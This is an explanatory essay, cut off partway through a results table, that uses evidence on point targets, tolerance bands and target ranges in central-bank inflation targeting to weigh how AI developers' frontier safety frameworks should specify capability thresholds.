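# Precise points or tolerance bands: how AI safety thresholds should be specified, and what inflation targeting suggests

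## Inflation targets, AI capability thresholds and the question they share

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on how they will respond as those models become more dangerous. A typical policy describes a level of ability, such as skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model reaches it. Should that level be a single line, or an interval within which the developer has some latitude? Outsiders can easily hold a developer to a single line, but nobody can measure a model's abilities exactly, so a model close to the line may test on the wrong side of it. An interval allows for that error but also gives the developer room to delay acting.

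Central banks have faced a similar choice since about 1990, when they began to announce numerical targets for inflation. Some chose a single number, some a number with a tolerance band around it, and some a range. Economists have studied which of these the public believes and which central banks meet in practice.

### How inflation targeting works

Inflation is the rate at which prices rise on average. If a loaf of bread cost £1 a year ago and costs £1.03 now, its price has risen by 3%. British statisticians measure inflation across the whole economy by collecting around 180,000 prices of about 700 goods and services every month, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation and the 2% target*.

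Under inflation targeting, a central bank announces a target rate of inflation and uses short-term interest rates to reach it. Kiley and Mishkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Inflation Targeting from the 1990s to 2020s*, list five elements: a public numerical target for the medium term, a commitment to price stability as the main goal, a forward-looking strategy that draws on many indicators, openness about plans and decisions, and accountability for the result. New Zealand was the first to adopt it, in 1990. Many central banks had previously tied their currency to another country's or tried to control the growth of the money supply. Jahan, in *Inflation Targeting*, explains that a currency peg left a country with little control over its own monetary policy, and that money-supply targets failed when the demand for money became unstable. According to the RBI Bulletin, the journal of India's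 central bank, 48 countries now target inflation.

Governments usually take part in choosing the inflation target. In Britain the government sets it at 2%, and the Bank of England is responsible for meeting it. In Canada the government and the central bank agree on it every five years. Their latest agreement runs from January 2027 to December 2031 and keeps the target at 2%, according to the Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*. The target is above zero because falling prices also do harm. People may put off spending while they wait for lower prices, and companies can fail as a result.

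The procedure is simple in principle. The central bank forecasts inflation, compares the forecast with the target, and adjusts interest rates by an amount that depends on the gap. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices.

Inflation also depends on what people expect. A union that expects prices to rise by 5% next year will ask for at least 5% more pay. An employer that expects its rivals to charge more will grant the rise and put up its own prices, and inflation comes out near 5% even if only the expectation started it. Grigoli's 2023 primer in the IMF magazine Finance & Development includes the line that today's expectations are "likely to become tomorrow's inflation reality". When everyone expects 2%, this effect helps the central bank, because wage and price decisions pull inflation towards 2% before the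 bank changes its interest rate. This is a large part of why central banks publish their targets, since a secret target could guide only the bank's own decisions.

Interest rates affect inflation slowly. Ehrmann (2021), in *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?*, cites estimates of one to two years from Sweden's central bank and six to eight quarters from Canada's, while Kiley and Mishkin put the lag at two years or more. In the meantime, a war or a bad harvest can move prices in ways no forecaster foresaw. Ehrmann studied 20 economies with inflation targets and found that every year, inflation in some of them was more than one percentage point away from the target.

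A central bank also does not always want to return to its target at once. When a jump in oil prices raises inflation and cuts output, forcing inflation down quickly would deepen the slump, so banks plan a gradual return. The Bank of Canada's *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026) describes the aim as returning inflation to the target over time, with some flexibility about how long that takes. In South Africa, the return usually takes one or two years, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Inflation targeting framework*. A miss in any one month is therefore weak evidence that a bank has broken its commitment. Kiley and Mishkin credit the economist Lars Svensson with the standard remedy, which is for the bank to publish its forecast and planned interest rates. The public can then judge immediately whether those plans would plausibly bring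 inflation back to target.

### Anchoring, credibility and time inconsistency

Anchoring is the degree to which expectations stay at the announced goal when actual outcomes move away from it. Canadian inflation reached 8.1% in 2022, a 40-year high. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem says in MPA's *Bank of Canada to hold inflation target at 2% in 2026* that the credibility of the 2% target helped to anchor long-term expectations even then. Economists can test such claims. Ehrmann checks whether professional forecasters change their predictions for this year and next when the latest inflation figure changes. If they fully trusted the target and the central bank's ability to hit it quickly, the latest figure would not affect their predictions.

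Credibility is the degree to which others believe that an announced commitment will be kept, and that belief helps make the commitment achievable. The South African Reserve Bank argues that when the public understands what monetary policy is for and trusts the central bank to deliver, "that in itself makes success more likely". Doubt makes the bank's task harder, because workers and firms who expect it to fail will protect themselves with higher wages and prices.

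One standing reason for doubt is time inconsistency, which arises when a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep. For example, a parent driving to the beach might warn two quarrelling children that one more fight means turning back. The warning is worth giving because children who believe it will behave. But if they fight anyway, turning back would spoil the parent's day too, so the parent would rather drive on, and children who realise this keep fighting.

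A central bank can be in the parent's position. It does best to promise low inflation, so that workers and firms agree on modest increases in pay and prices. Once they have signed their contracts, the bank can cut interest rates to raise output and employment temporarily, but this causes more inflation than it promised. Workers and firms come to expect this and build the higher inflation into their contracts, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. Kiley and Mishkin trace this reasoning to a 1983 paper by the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon. Some critics have objected that inflation targeting leaves central banks too free to behave this way. Kiley and Mishkin reply that targeting works as "constrained discretion", in which the bank chooses how to respond to each shock but must answer publicly for where inflation ends up.

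### Three ways of writing the target

Ehrmann sorts inflation targets into three types. One is the point target, a single number such as Britain's 2%. The governor of the Bank of England must write to the finance minister whenever inflation goes above 3% or below 1%, and the letter must explain how the Bank will return inflation to 2%. The one-point margin determines only when a letter is due, and the goal remains 2%.

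A tolerance band is a stated interval around a point target within which the central bank accepts misses while still aiming for the point. South Africa adopted one in November 2025, when it replaced a range of 3% to 6% with a target of 3%, plus or minus one percentage point. The band is there to absorb unexpected shocks, according to the South African Government's *Treasury and South African Reserve Bank announce new inflation target*. Moonstone's *SARB clarifies 3% inflation target as policy shifts draw mixed reactions* reports that, days later, the central bank's governor, Lesetja Kganyago, denied that the bank would be indifferent to inflation anywhere between 2% and 4%, and added, "We want to be at 3%."

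A target range is a goal expressed as an interval, with no preferred number inside it. Australia announced a range of 2% to 3% for inflation in 1993 but has since added a midpoint, according to *Moving targets?* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements study.

A tolerance band and a target range differ when inflation is inside the interval but off centre. If inflation is 3.8%, South Africa's central bank has missed its 3% target by an amount it can accept, and it should be bringing inflation back to 3%. A bank with a target range of 2% to 4% would have nothing to correct. Real cases can be harder to classify. Ehrmann counts Canada's target as a range, whereas the Bank of Canada now describes a 2% target at the midpoint of a 1% to 3% band. Ehrmann concedes that a range with an emphasised midpoint, such as New Zealand's, may differ little in practice from a point with a tolerance band.

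There are reasonable arguments both for and against the view that a target range helps anchor the public's inflation expectations. One argument against it, which Ehrmann calls the flexibility hypothesis, is that a range gives people less to fix their expectations on, at least for the next year or two. A bank with a point target has to aim its policy at that point, so anyone who reads its forecast can tell roughly where inflation should go. A bank with a range can aim for any path that stays inside it.

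The credibility-enhancement hypothesis predicts the opposite. Because no central bank controls inflation precisely, a bank that announces a point will almost always miss it, and the public may see each miss as a failure. An interval signals that control is imperfect, and the bank can keep inflation inside it most of the time, which should strengthen belief in the target. Ehrmann warns, however, that once a bank has given itself this extra room, inflation outside the interval may damage its credibility more than missing a point would have. A central bank therefore faces a trade-off when it chooses the width, because a wide interval is easy to stay inside but tells people little about what inflation to expect.

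### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In AI, the corresponding commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic are among the companies that have one, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit. The frameworks tend to cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

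Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might commit that if a model can guide a person with ordinary scientific training through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has protected it against theft and blocked such requests. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, and governments or other outsiders can run their own. The OECD counts the required safeguards as part of the threshold, while other writers mean only the level of ability.

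A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability or amount of harm instead of a model capability. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing stay at or below one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template for a rule that a model must add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

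Risk is closer than capability to what people care about. The same ability may do little harm in a model that only a few vetted researchers can use, and a great deal in one that anyone can download. But to estimate the risk, somebody has to guess how many people would attempt a given crime, how many of them would have managed without the model, and how well the safeguards would hold. Participants in the summit discussion pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, so there are few past incidents to calculate from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss numerical limits. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* proposes that companies should define risk thresholds as a matter of principle, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. It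 also argues that regulators have the most legitimacy to define how much risk is too much.

### Four possible answers

Time inconsistency affects capability thresholds too. A developer can easily promise to halt at some level of ability while that level is still far off. The promise is harder to keep once a model reaches that level, because the developer has already paid for its training and a rival may be about to release something similar. The form of the threshold affects how easily the developer can evade the promise and how often it will have to act on a faulty measurement. There are four broad answers to the question of which form to choose.

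- The developer can draw a precise line, naming one level of ability in advance and acting whenever a model reaches it. Outsiders can then see whether the developer kept its word, though a result close to the line will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.
- It can announce an interval, with a lower and an upper level, and use its judgement about results that fall between them. This acknowledges that tests are imprecise and leaves room for new information, while outsiders lose the ability to predict what the developer will do inside the interval.
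- It can keep a precise line and add a safety margin or an early-warning threshold below it, so that action or closer testing begins before a model reaches the level thought dangerous. An error of measurement is then more likely to cause needless caution than unnoticed danger, and the developer bears the cost of precautions that some models did not need.
- It can set no line in advance and instead argue a case for each model, with evidence that the model is safe enough to use in the way proposed. Such a case can take account of whatever is peculiar to the model and its safeguards, but nobody has settled beforehand what would count as failure.

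The first frontier safety frameworks date from 2023, so there is little history against which to judge these answers. Central banks have more than three decades of experience with inflation targets. Ehrmann's data on 20 economies, which run to February 2020, contain 4,759 monthly observations of a target in force: 1,166 for point targets, 2,107 for points with tolerance bands and 1,486 for ranges. South Korea and Poland have each tried all three types. *Moving targets?* draws on documents covering changes in the frameworks of 26 central banks since 1990, and *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations*, a Banque de France working paper, uses data from 29 countries between 2005 and 2020 to study longer-term inflation expectations.

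These records also include regular measurements of whether informed people believed the central banks' promises, which is rare in the study of public promises. Every month the firm Consensus Economics asks professional forecasters in many countries what inflation they expect this year and next. When a central bank misses its target, economists can compare forecasts from before and after the miss.

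## What economic models say about precise and vague commitments

A central bank that wants people to expect 2% inflation could promise to deliver 2%. Economists have used small mathematical models of the bank, the public and the economy to work out when people would believe such a promise, and when a looser one would serve the bank better. The answers differ, mostly because the economists assumed different things about what people know and how people form expectations.

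### Why people may not believe a precise promise

A textbook version of Barro and Gordon's argument about time inconsistency needs only two equations. One describes what the bank wants, as a loss that it tries to keep small:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation and π* is the target. Output is y per cent above the level the economy can sustain, k is the value of y the bank would like, and λ is the weight the bank gives to output. The other equation is y = π − πᵉ, where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages and prices. Output therefore exceeds its sustainable level only when inflation is higher than people expected.

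Suppose the target is 2%, k is 2 and λ is one half. If people believe the promise of 2% and the bank keeps it, the bank's loss is 2. But once people have signed contracts that assume 2%, the bank can cut its loss to 1.3 by raising inflation to about 2.7%. People who foresee this will expect 2.7%, which leads the bank to prefer about 2.9%, and so on until inflation reaches 3%. At that point, the harm to the bank from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit from the extra output. Because people now expect 3%, output is no higher than it would have been at 2%, and the loss is 3. Economists call the extra percentage point of inflation the inflation bias. It equals λ times k, so it disappears if the bank aims only for the output the economy can sustain.

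In that example everyone knows what the bank wants, but Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, considered a central bank that keeps its goals private and would gain by misleading people about them. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that anyone can send freely and nobody can verify. As Conlon explains in *Can the government talk cheap?*, Stein's Federal Reserve has a secret target, T, for the exchange rate, but it also wants to keep interest rates steady, so it plans to do only half of what the target would require. If people expected it to go all the way to T, that expectation alone would move the exchange rate there at once, so the Fed wants them to believe that its target is twice what it really is. If people took its word, it would announce double its true target. They know this, so no exact number is credible.

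Stein found that the Fed can still be believed if it announces only an interval that contains its target. To lie, it would have to name a different interval, and a lie that large would push expectations further than it wants. The further the target is from zero, the more the Fed wants to exaggerate it, so the intervals get wider. The points dividing them are in the ratio 1 to 6 to 35.

Stein took this idea from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their standard example, a sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a receiver must act on it. The sender could be a department that knows how much money a project needs, between nothing and £1 million, and the receiver a finance office that wants to grant exactly that amount. The department would like £50,000 more than it needs, which is a bias of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.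 If the finance office believed exact figures, the department would always add £50,000, so the finance office cannot believe them.

It can believe the words "small", "medium" and "large" if they have the following meanings:

| Statement | What the project needs | What the finance office grants |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to £133,000 | £67,000 |
| Medium | £133,000 to £467,000 | £300,000 |
| Large | Above £467,000 | £733,000 |

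The finance office grants the middle of whichever interval the department reports, which is its best guess. A department that needs £100,000 would like £150,000. If it tells the truth, it gets £67,000, which is £83,000 less than it would like, but if it says "medium", it gets £300,000, which is £150,000 more than it would like. It therefore tells the truth, assuming that it dislikes excess as much as shortage.

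Each dividing point must be where a department would be indifferent between two statements. A department that needs exactly £133,000 would like £183,000, which is halfway between the grants of £67,000 and £300,000. To meet this condition, each interval must be £200,000 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. Four intervals would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to £1.2 million. With a bias of £10,000, up to seven intervals would fit, and with a bias of £250,000 or more, the department could say nothing credible. The department can therefore speak more precisely when its interests are closer to those of the finance office.

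Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, applied the same reasoning to a regulator that wants banks to take less risk than they would choose. He concluded that pressing an agency to publish more may not be productive. Videotapes of its meetings would probably be as vague as its official statements, because publication would not remove the reason for the vagueness. The agency would make precise and truthful statements only if something brought its interests closer to the banks' or bound it to its word.

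A serious objection is that nothing prevents the department from making up a new interval. If it needs £200,000, it could say "between £200,000 and £300,000" and hope to receive the £250,000 it wants. The finance office would learn to discount such statements, the department would exaggerate further, and the arrangement would break down. Conlon shows that Stein's result holds only if a tiny change in an announcement can cause a large jump in what people believe, and he finds such jumps implausible. Haubrich adds that when an announcement has many listeners, their different reactions average out into a smooth response, which makes jumps even less likely. He calls cheap talk an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for vagueness.

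Stein's argument also applies only to statements that nobody can check. Inflation figures come out every month, so people can compare them with a published target and would notice if a bank habitually exaggerated. The argument applies more directly to what a central bank says about its own intentions and forecasts. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025) models a central bank that is unsure of its forecasts and is deliberately imprecise because the public may misjudge how unsure it is. Gati and Handlan compared the model with internal Fed documents and newspaper reports and found that the Fed's communication largely fits it.

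Precise statements can cause another problem even when people believe them. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of the market for US government debt from 1994 to 2025. Markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise, and the researchers argue that precise guidance about interest rates several years ahead can backfire by causing large swings. The study concerns the path of interest rates, which a central bank may have good reason to change, rather than the inflation target.

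### When a more lenient rule is easier to believe

People may also doubt a promise because they do not know what kind of policymaker made it. Dovis and Kirpalani (2019), in *Rules without Commitment*, suppose that some policymakers always follow the rules while others do so only when it suits them. The public cannot tell which kind it faces and learns by watching what the policymaker does. The more people believe the policymaker is committed, the better they behave, for instance by asking for modest pay rises.

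A strict rule can destroy that belief. Suppose a parent threatens to turn the car round if the children fight again. A soft parent will not do it, so after the next fight the children will know that the parent is soft. If the threat had been to withhold ice cream, even a soft parent might have carried it out. The children would still be unsure how strict the parent was, and later threats would keep some of their force. Dovis and Kirpalani find that in many economies it is best to preserve this uncertainty. When a policymaker's reputation is not too high, the best rule is the strictest one that even an opportunistic policymaker would keep.

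They also find that opaque rules are better than transparent ones if the policymaker's reputation is high enough, probably because such a policymaker has a lot to lose from a visible breach and opacity makes breaches harder to see. But this result doesn't justify vagueness for policymakers with weak reputations, who are usually the ones outsiders most want to hold to a precise commitment. In both cases, the helpful uncertainty is about the policymaker's character.

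### Bands as contracts

If a central bank gains by breaking its promise, a government could penalize it for doing so. One proposal is an inflation contract, which charges the central bank a fixed penalty for every percentage point of inflation. In the example with the 3% outcome, a penalty of 2 units of loss per point would exactly cancel the temptation and bring inflation back to 2%. Another proposal is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. However, a contract that fines a central bank in proportion to inflation is hard to write, and an unusually anti-inflation governor may do too little to help when a shock cuts output.

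*Inflation Band Targeting and Optimal Inflation Contracts* (Mishkin and Westelius, 2008) shows that a band can provide many of the same benefits as a contract. It starts from the temptation that Barro and Gordon described. If leaving the band has bad consequences for the bank, aiming for higher inflation is riskier because a shock is more likely to push inflation above the band. This risk acts like the penalty in the contract. The bank can also cite it when politicians ask for lower interest rates.

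A band reduces the temptation to raise inflation only if someone penalizes the central bank for leaving it. The band must also be fairly narrow, since a bank could raise inflation by a full point inside a very wide one without much risk of leaving it.

### How wide a band should be

Central bankers recognised early the trade-off between a band that is easy to stay inside and one that influences what people expect. Charles Freedman of the Bank of Canada described it in 1995, in a passage quoted in *Inflation Targeting and Target Instability* (Tetlow, 2008). The bank's research had called for a wider band, but officials chose a narrower one because a very wide band might have suggested that they were not serious about bringing inflation down. According to Tetlow, inflation then left the band much less often than the research had implied.

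Tetlow ran FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy, 500 times for 200 quarters each, with random shocks like those of the 1980s and early 1990s. Some runs had a fixed inflation target. In others, the central bank's actual target drifted at random, either within limits or without any. This drift could represent a committee that cannot agree on an exact number, or a bank that tolerates a little more inflation whenever fighting it looks likely to harm the economy. The table shows how often inflation fell outside each of three intervals around the long-run target.

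| Interval for inflation | Target fixed | Target drifts within ±0.5 points | Target drifts within ±1 point | Target drifts within ±1.5 points | Target drifts without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 28% | 28% | 34% | 43% | 70% |
| ±1.5 points | 10% | 11% | 15% | 22% | 57% |
| ±2 points | 3% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 45% |

Even a bank that never wavers from its target misses the common band of plus or minus one percentage point more than 25% of the time, and each miss lasts about nine months on average. To bring misses below 10%, the band must extend about two points on each side, which Tetlow considers too wide to mean much in an economy like that of the United States. So a bank that promises to stay within one point cannot always keep that promise, unless it makes clear that it expects some misses.

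The table also shows that removing the last half point of drift in the bank's target makes little difference. Narrowing the drift from one point to half a point reduces the share of quarters in which inflation leaves the ±1.5-point interval from 15% to 11%. Eliminating the drift reduces it only to 10%. Most of the remaining misses come from shocks to wages and prices that monetary policy cannot offset in time.

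### What happens when people believe the limits

Tetlow found that limits can help to control inflation even before the bank acts. Suppose everyone knows that the bank's real target never strays more than one percentage point from the middle of its range. When the target is close to the upper limit, it has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. Firms that set prices for months ahead therefore expect lower inflation later, and they raise prices less today. When the target is almost one point above the middle, inflation averages only about 0.55 points above the middle. Economists had already found a similar pattern, called the honeymoon effect, in currencies that governments promise to keep within limits.

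Tetlow compared two rules for setting interest rates, one designed for a bank that cares mainly about inflation and the other for a bank that cares mainly about output. When price-setters believed the limits, the bank that cares mainly about inflation surprisingly did better with the rule designed for the other bank, which reduced its loss by 12%. The tougher rule, designed for the inflation-focused bank, kept inflation closer to the target but made output much less steady. Its toughness also helped less because price-setters who believed the limits were already helping to control inflation.

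These results depend on Tetlow's assumption that people know the limits and fully believe them. He acknowledges that a central bank may not earn that belief just by keeping its word. When the target is near the middle of a wide band, inflation behaves almost exactly as it would without limits, so people watching it could not tell that the bank was honouring them. This may explain why central banks put so much effort into explaining their targets. Tetlow concludes that his results favour point targets over ranges, though he also finds that eliminating the drift entirely is not generally worthwhile.

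Beechey and Österholm (2018), in *Point versus Band Targets for Inflation*, dropped the assumption that the public fully believes the central bank. People in their model ignore the bank's announcements and forecast inflation only from past inflation, giving more weight to recent figures. In one version of the model, the bank always aims for 2%. In the other, it can aim anywhere between 1% and 3%, does not tell the public its aim, and tends to raise it when a shock pushes inflation up. Beechey and Österholm call this a band target, but it is closer to a target range because the bank has no fixed point inside the interval.

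Output is steadier with the moving aim, because the bank does not try to offset every shock, but inflation is less steady. When people update their forecasts slowly, the variance of inflation (a measure of how widely it swings) is 1.09 with the fixed point and 1.31 with the moving aim. When they update quickly, the figures are 1.25 and 1.66. The moving aim raises the variance more in that case because people mistake temporary rises in inflation for lasting ones and build them into their forecasts.

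Which version is better depends on how much the bank cares about output. If it gives inflation and output equal weight, the fixed point is better at every speed of learning. The moving aim is better when inflation has a weight of only 10%. Based on Beechey and Österholm's figures, the moving aim becomes better when the weight on inflation falls below about 21% with slow learning and about 12% with fast learning. They believe real central banks put more weight on inflation than that.

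The point target does better in this model only because the bank behaves steadily. Nobody in the model responds to announcements, so the result is not evidence that announcing a single number anchors expectations. A bank that announced a range and always aimed for its middle would do just as well. The economist Lars Svensson suggested in 2011 that banks with ranges do seem to aim for the middle, and that the form of the target therefore makes little practical difference.

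Others are more worried about using a band. Beechey and Österholm cite a 2008 warning by Mishkin, one of the two economists behind the contract argument, that a band can confuse people about the objective, including the bank's own staff. If some officials think 2.9% is a success and others think it is nearly a point too high, they will disagree about interest rates, and the public will struggle to tell what the bank is aiming for. Mishkin's two positions are compatible, because the consequences of leaving a band can discipline a bank even when it is unclear where inside the band the bank should aim.

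### What the bank does inside the band

A central bank with a tolerance band must still decide how to respond when inflation is off target but inside the band. Athanasios Orphanides and Volker Wieland showed in 2000 that a weak response, or none, can be the best policy if misses do no harm until inflation leaves a certain zone, or if inflation responds nonlinearly to output. In the second case, for example, moderate changes in output might hardly affect inflation, so trying to correct a small miss would reduce employment and achieve little.

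Le Bihan, Marx and Matheron (2021), in *Inflation tolerance ranges in the New Keynesian model*, point out that Orphanides and Wieland's model is backward-looking, meaning that inflation depends on the past and not on what people expect the bank to do next. They studied the same question in the New Keynesian model, the standard one for monetary policy, where people look ahead and understand how the bank will behave. In their version, the bank has a point target in the middle of a band and responds more strongly to inflation outside the band than inside it.

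A response strength of 1.5 means that the bank eventually raises its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for every point by which inflation exceeds the target. A response above 1 matters because borrowers care about the interest rate after subtracting inflation. If inflation rises by one point and the bank raises its rate by only half a point, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms.

A weak response inside the band can make inflation self-fulfilling. Suppose an unfounded rumour leads people to expect higher inflation. If the bank does nothing while inflation is inside the band, the expected rise in prices makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people spend more and prices do rise. With a response above 1, the bank would raise the real cost of borrowing and the rumour would prove false. Le Bihan and colleagues prove that the response inside the band has to be above about 1 to rule this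 out, or slightly lower if the bank also responds to output. Threatening very strong action outside the band does not help, because the self-fulfilling movements can take place entirely inside it.

Such movements are smaller when the band is narrower, and Le Bihan and colleagues accept that a bank with a very narrow band might be able to tolerate them. Their proof also depends on people being able to look ahead and work out what the bank will do. In Beechey and Österholm's model, people only extrapolate from past inflation, so a rumour would not change their expectations.

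A bank might instead respond a little less inside the band and more outside it. Le Bihan and colleagues calculated how much more, using figures typical of the euro area and a band of plus or minus one point. If the bank lowers its response inside the band from 1.5 to 1.4, it has to raise its response outside from 1.5 to about 1.75 to keep inflation equally stable. Le Bihan, Marx and Matheron's *Pitfalls of Inflation Tolerance Ranges* (2022), a shorter account, gives 1.8. The outside response therefore has to rise by two and a half to three times as much as the inside response falls. At the lower ratio, cutting the inside response from 1.5 to 1 would require an outside response of 2.75. That is an extrapolation, since the simulations did not go below an inside response of 1.1, and self-fulfilling inflation becomes possible at a response of roughly 1.

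Two explanations for this poor trade-off appear in the working paper. The more convincing one is that people know the bank will respond less forcefully as soon as inflation is back inside the band. They therefore expect inflation to linger, and the forceful action outside the band achieves less than it would if they expected it to continue. The other explanation is that inflation is seldom outside the band, so the stronger response rarely applies. This fits badly with the simulations, in which inflation is outside the band more than half of the time.

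After a large shock, the bank also has to raise interest rates further than it would if it always responded strongly, because it has to overcome the expectation that it will soon relax. Some supporters of bands had hoped that they would protect financial stability by allowing gentler policy, but Le Bihan and colleagues argue that a band adopted for that reason would defeat its own purpose. The wider the band, the more strongly the bank has to respond outside it to make up for its weak response inside, and with a very wide band almost no response is strong enough.

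These results held when Le Bihan and colleagues varied the size of the shocks, how often firms change prices and how quickly the bank adjusts its interest rate, and when interest rates could not fall below zero. A 2020 study by Hess Chung and colleagues, which used the same FRB/US model as Tetlow, likewise found that a bank indifferent to inflation inside a range was worse at stabilising the economy. But Le Bihan and colleagues left out the main argument for bands, which is that they can make a bank more credible and its performance easier to judge. A band can do neither in their model because people already understand the bank perfectly. Their results therefore show how much harm comes from being lenient inside a band, but cannot show whether having a band is worthwhile.

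A band leaves open how long inflation may stay away from the target. In one of Le Bihan and colleagues' examples, a small rise in inflation that stays inside the band takes about four quarters to fall by half, while a larger rise that goes outside takes about three. Such patience is defensible, but to outsiders it can look the same as neglect. Some central banks have dealt with this by promising to return inflation to target within a fixed period. Tetlow cites the Bank of England as an example, and notes that a deadline people believe has much the same effect as limits they believe, because in both cases they expect inflation to end up at a known place. A deadline also gives outsiders something to check while inflation is still inside the band but, like any precise promise, it can become damaging to keep after a new shock.

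### Where the models agree and where they conflict

Most of the inflation-targeting models favour a bank that keeps aiming for one fixed number. Tetlow's results favour points over ranges, and Beechey and Österholm's favour a fixed aim unless the bank cares far more about output than about inflation. Le Bihan and colleagues show what can go wrong if a bank stops responding to inflation inside its band. The case for an interval comes from Mishkin and Westelius, who value the discipline its edges impose on the bank, and from Orphanides and Wieland, in whose model inaction can be right. Le Bihan and colleagues leave open whether inaction would still be right when people look ahead. Only the conduct of real central banks can show whether they relax inside their bands.

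The models conflict most over whether people will believe a precise statement. In Stein's model, the central bank cannot be believed when it is precise, while Tetlow assumes that people believe the limits. The difference is whether anyone can check the statement. This matters for AI because a capability threshold involves statements of both kinds. If a developer publishes a test and the score that will trigger stronger safeguards, outsiders who can run the test can see whether the developer kept its word. If it reports its own private judgement of how dangerous a model is, its position is much closer to that of Stein's central bank, and demanding a more exact number will not make it report more honestly.

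Tetlow finds that tighter limits help most when a bank's aims are erratic, provided that people believe the limits. But people have the least reason to believe an erratic bank. Dovis and Kirpalani would choose the strictest limit that even an opportunistic policymaker would keep, and accept that this may be looser than the ideal. Mishkin and Westelius suggest making a stricter limit believable by having someone else penalize the policymaker for crossing it.

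None of the models of bands and points allows for error in measuring inflation. They assume that the bank and the public both see the true figure, and that inflation misses the target because of shocks or the bank's own choices. The models therefore don't show how wide an interval should be when the main problem is uncertainty about whether a threshold has been crossed.

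## A laboratory experiment on band and point targets

An experiment can measure how people respond to an announced target, which economic models have to assume. In *Band or Point Inflation Targeting?*, Cornand and M'baye (2016) asked 96 people in Lyon, mostly undergraduates in engineering and business, to forecast inflation in a simulated economy. All of them learned that the central bank wanted inflation between 4% and 6%, and half also learned that it was aiming for 5%. The bank behaved identically in both cases, so any difference in the results came from the announcement or from chance.

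Cornand and M'baye call the two announcements a band target and a point target. The band target is really a target range, because it names no preferred number, and the point target is a point with a tolerance band. They did not test a 5% target without a band.

### How forecasts became inflation

The subjects worked in groups of six for 60 periods. In each period they forecast inflation for the next one, and a computer averaged the six forecasts and put the average into three equations:

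- Output: y = y₋₁ − (i − πᵉ) + demand shock
- Inflation: π = 0.99πᵉ + 0.3y + supply shock
- Interest rate: i = 5 + 1.5(π − 5) + 0.5y

Here πᵉ is the average forecast, i is the interest rate, y is again output relative to its sustainable level, and y₋₁ is its value one period earlier. The equations are a simple version of the New Keynesian model. The bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point by which inflation exceeds 5%, and by half a point for each point of extra output. Together the equations give:

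π = 0.38 + 0.92πᵉ + 0.15y₋₁ + shock

If output was at its sustainable level in the previous period and there is no shock, an average forecast of 4% produces inflation of about 4.0%, and one of 6% produces about 5.9%. Forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and the bank corrects them only a little each period.

The subjects never saw these equations. Instructions described in words how the economy worked, and a screen showed past inflation, output and interest rates along with the subject's own earlier forecasts. Each subject earned 120 units for an exact forecast, 40 for one that was off by one percentage point, and nothing for an error of three points or more. They earned about €15 on average for a 45-minute session. Since pay depended only on accuracy, they had no reason to repeat the bank's target unless they thought inflation would be close to it.

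Cornand and M'baye ran each announcement with small shocks (a variance of 0.08, or about 0.3 percentage points in a typical period) and with large ones (a variance of 0.5, or about 0.7 points). That made four treatments, with four sessions each. For each size of shock, they used the same random sequence with both announcements, so luck with the shocks could not favour either. In the journal version, *Band or point inflation targeting?* (2018), they specify that the shocks were uncorrelated, so one period's shock gave no clue to the next.

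The bank aimed for 5% in every treatment and responded just as strongly inside the interval as outside it, so the results could not reflect the leniency inside a band that Le Bihan and colleagues warn about. The instructions were less clear about this than the equations. Subjects in the point treatments read that the bank would raise interest rates when inflation was above 6% and cut them when it was below 4%, although the bank responded to every deviation from 5%.

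### Results with small and large shocks

Before the experiment, Cornand and M'baye simulated two extreme kinds of forecaster. With small shocks, people who always forecast 5% would produce average inflation of 4.80% with a variance of 0.51, compared with 4.31% and 1.28 for people who ignored the target and projected past inflation. If naming the point persuades people to forecast 5%, it should therefore bring inflation closer to 5% and make it steadier.

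The table gives the results of the experiment. The figures describe the average of the four sessions in each treatment. The standard deviation measures how much a series varies.

| | Small shocks, 4–6% only | Small shocks, 5% named | Large shocks, 4–6% only | Large shocks, 5% named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 4.62% | 4.75% | 5.03% | 5.03% |
| Standard deviation of inflation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
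| Average output gap | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Standard deviation of output gap | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average interest rate | 4.57% | 4.73% | 5.03% | 5.03% |
| Standard deviation of interest rate | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

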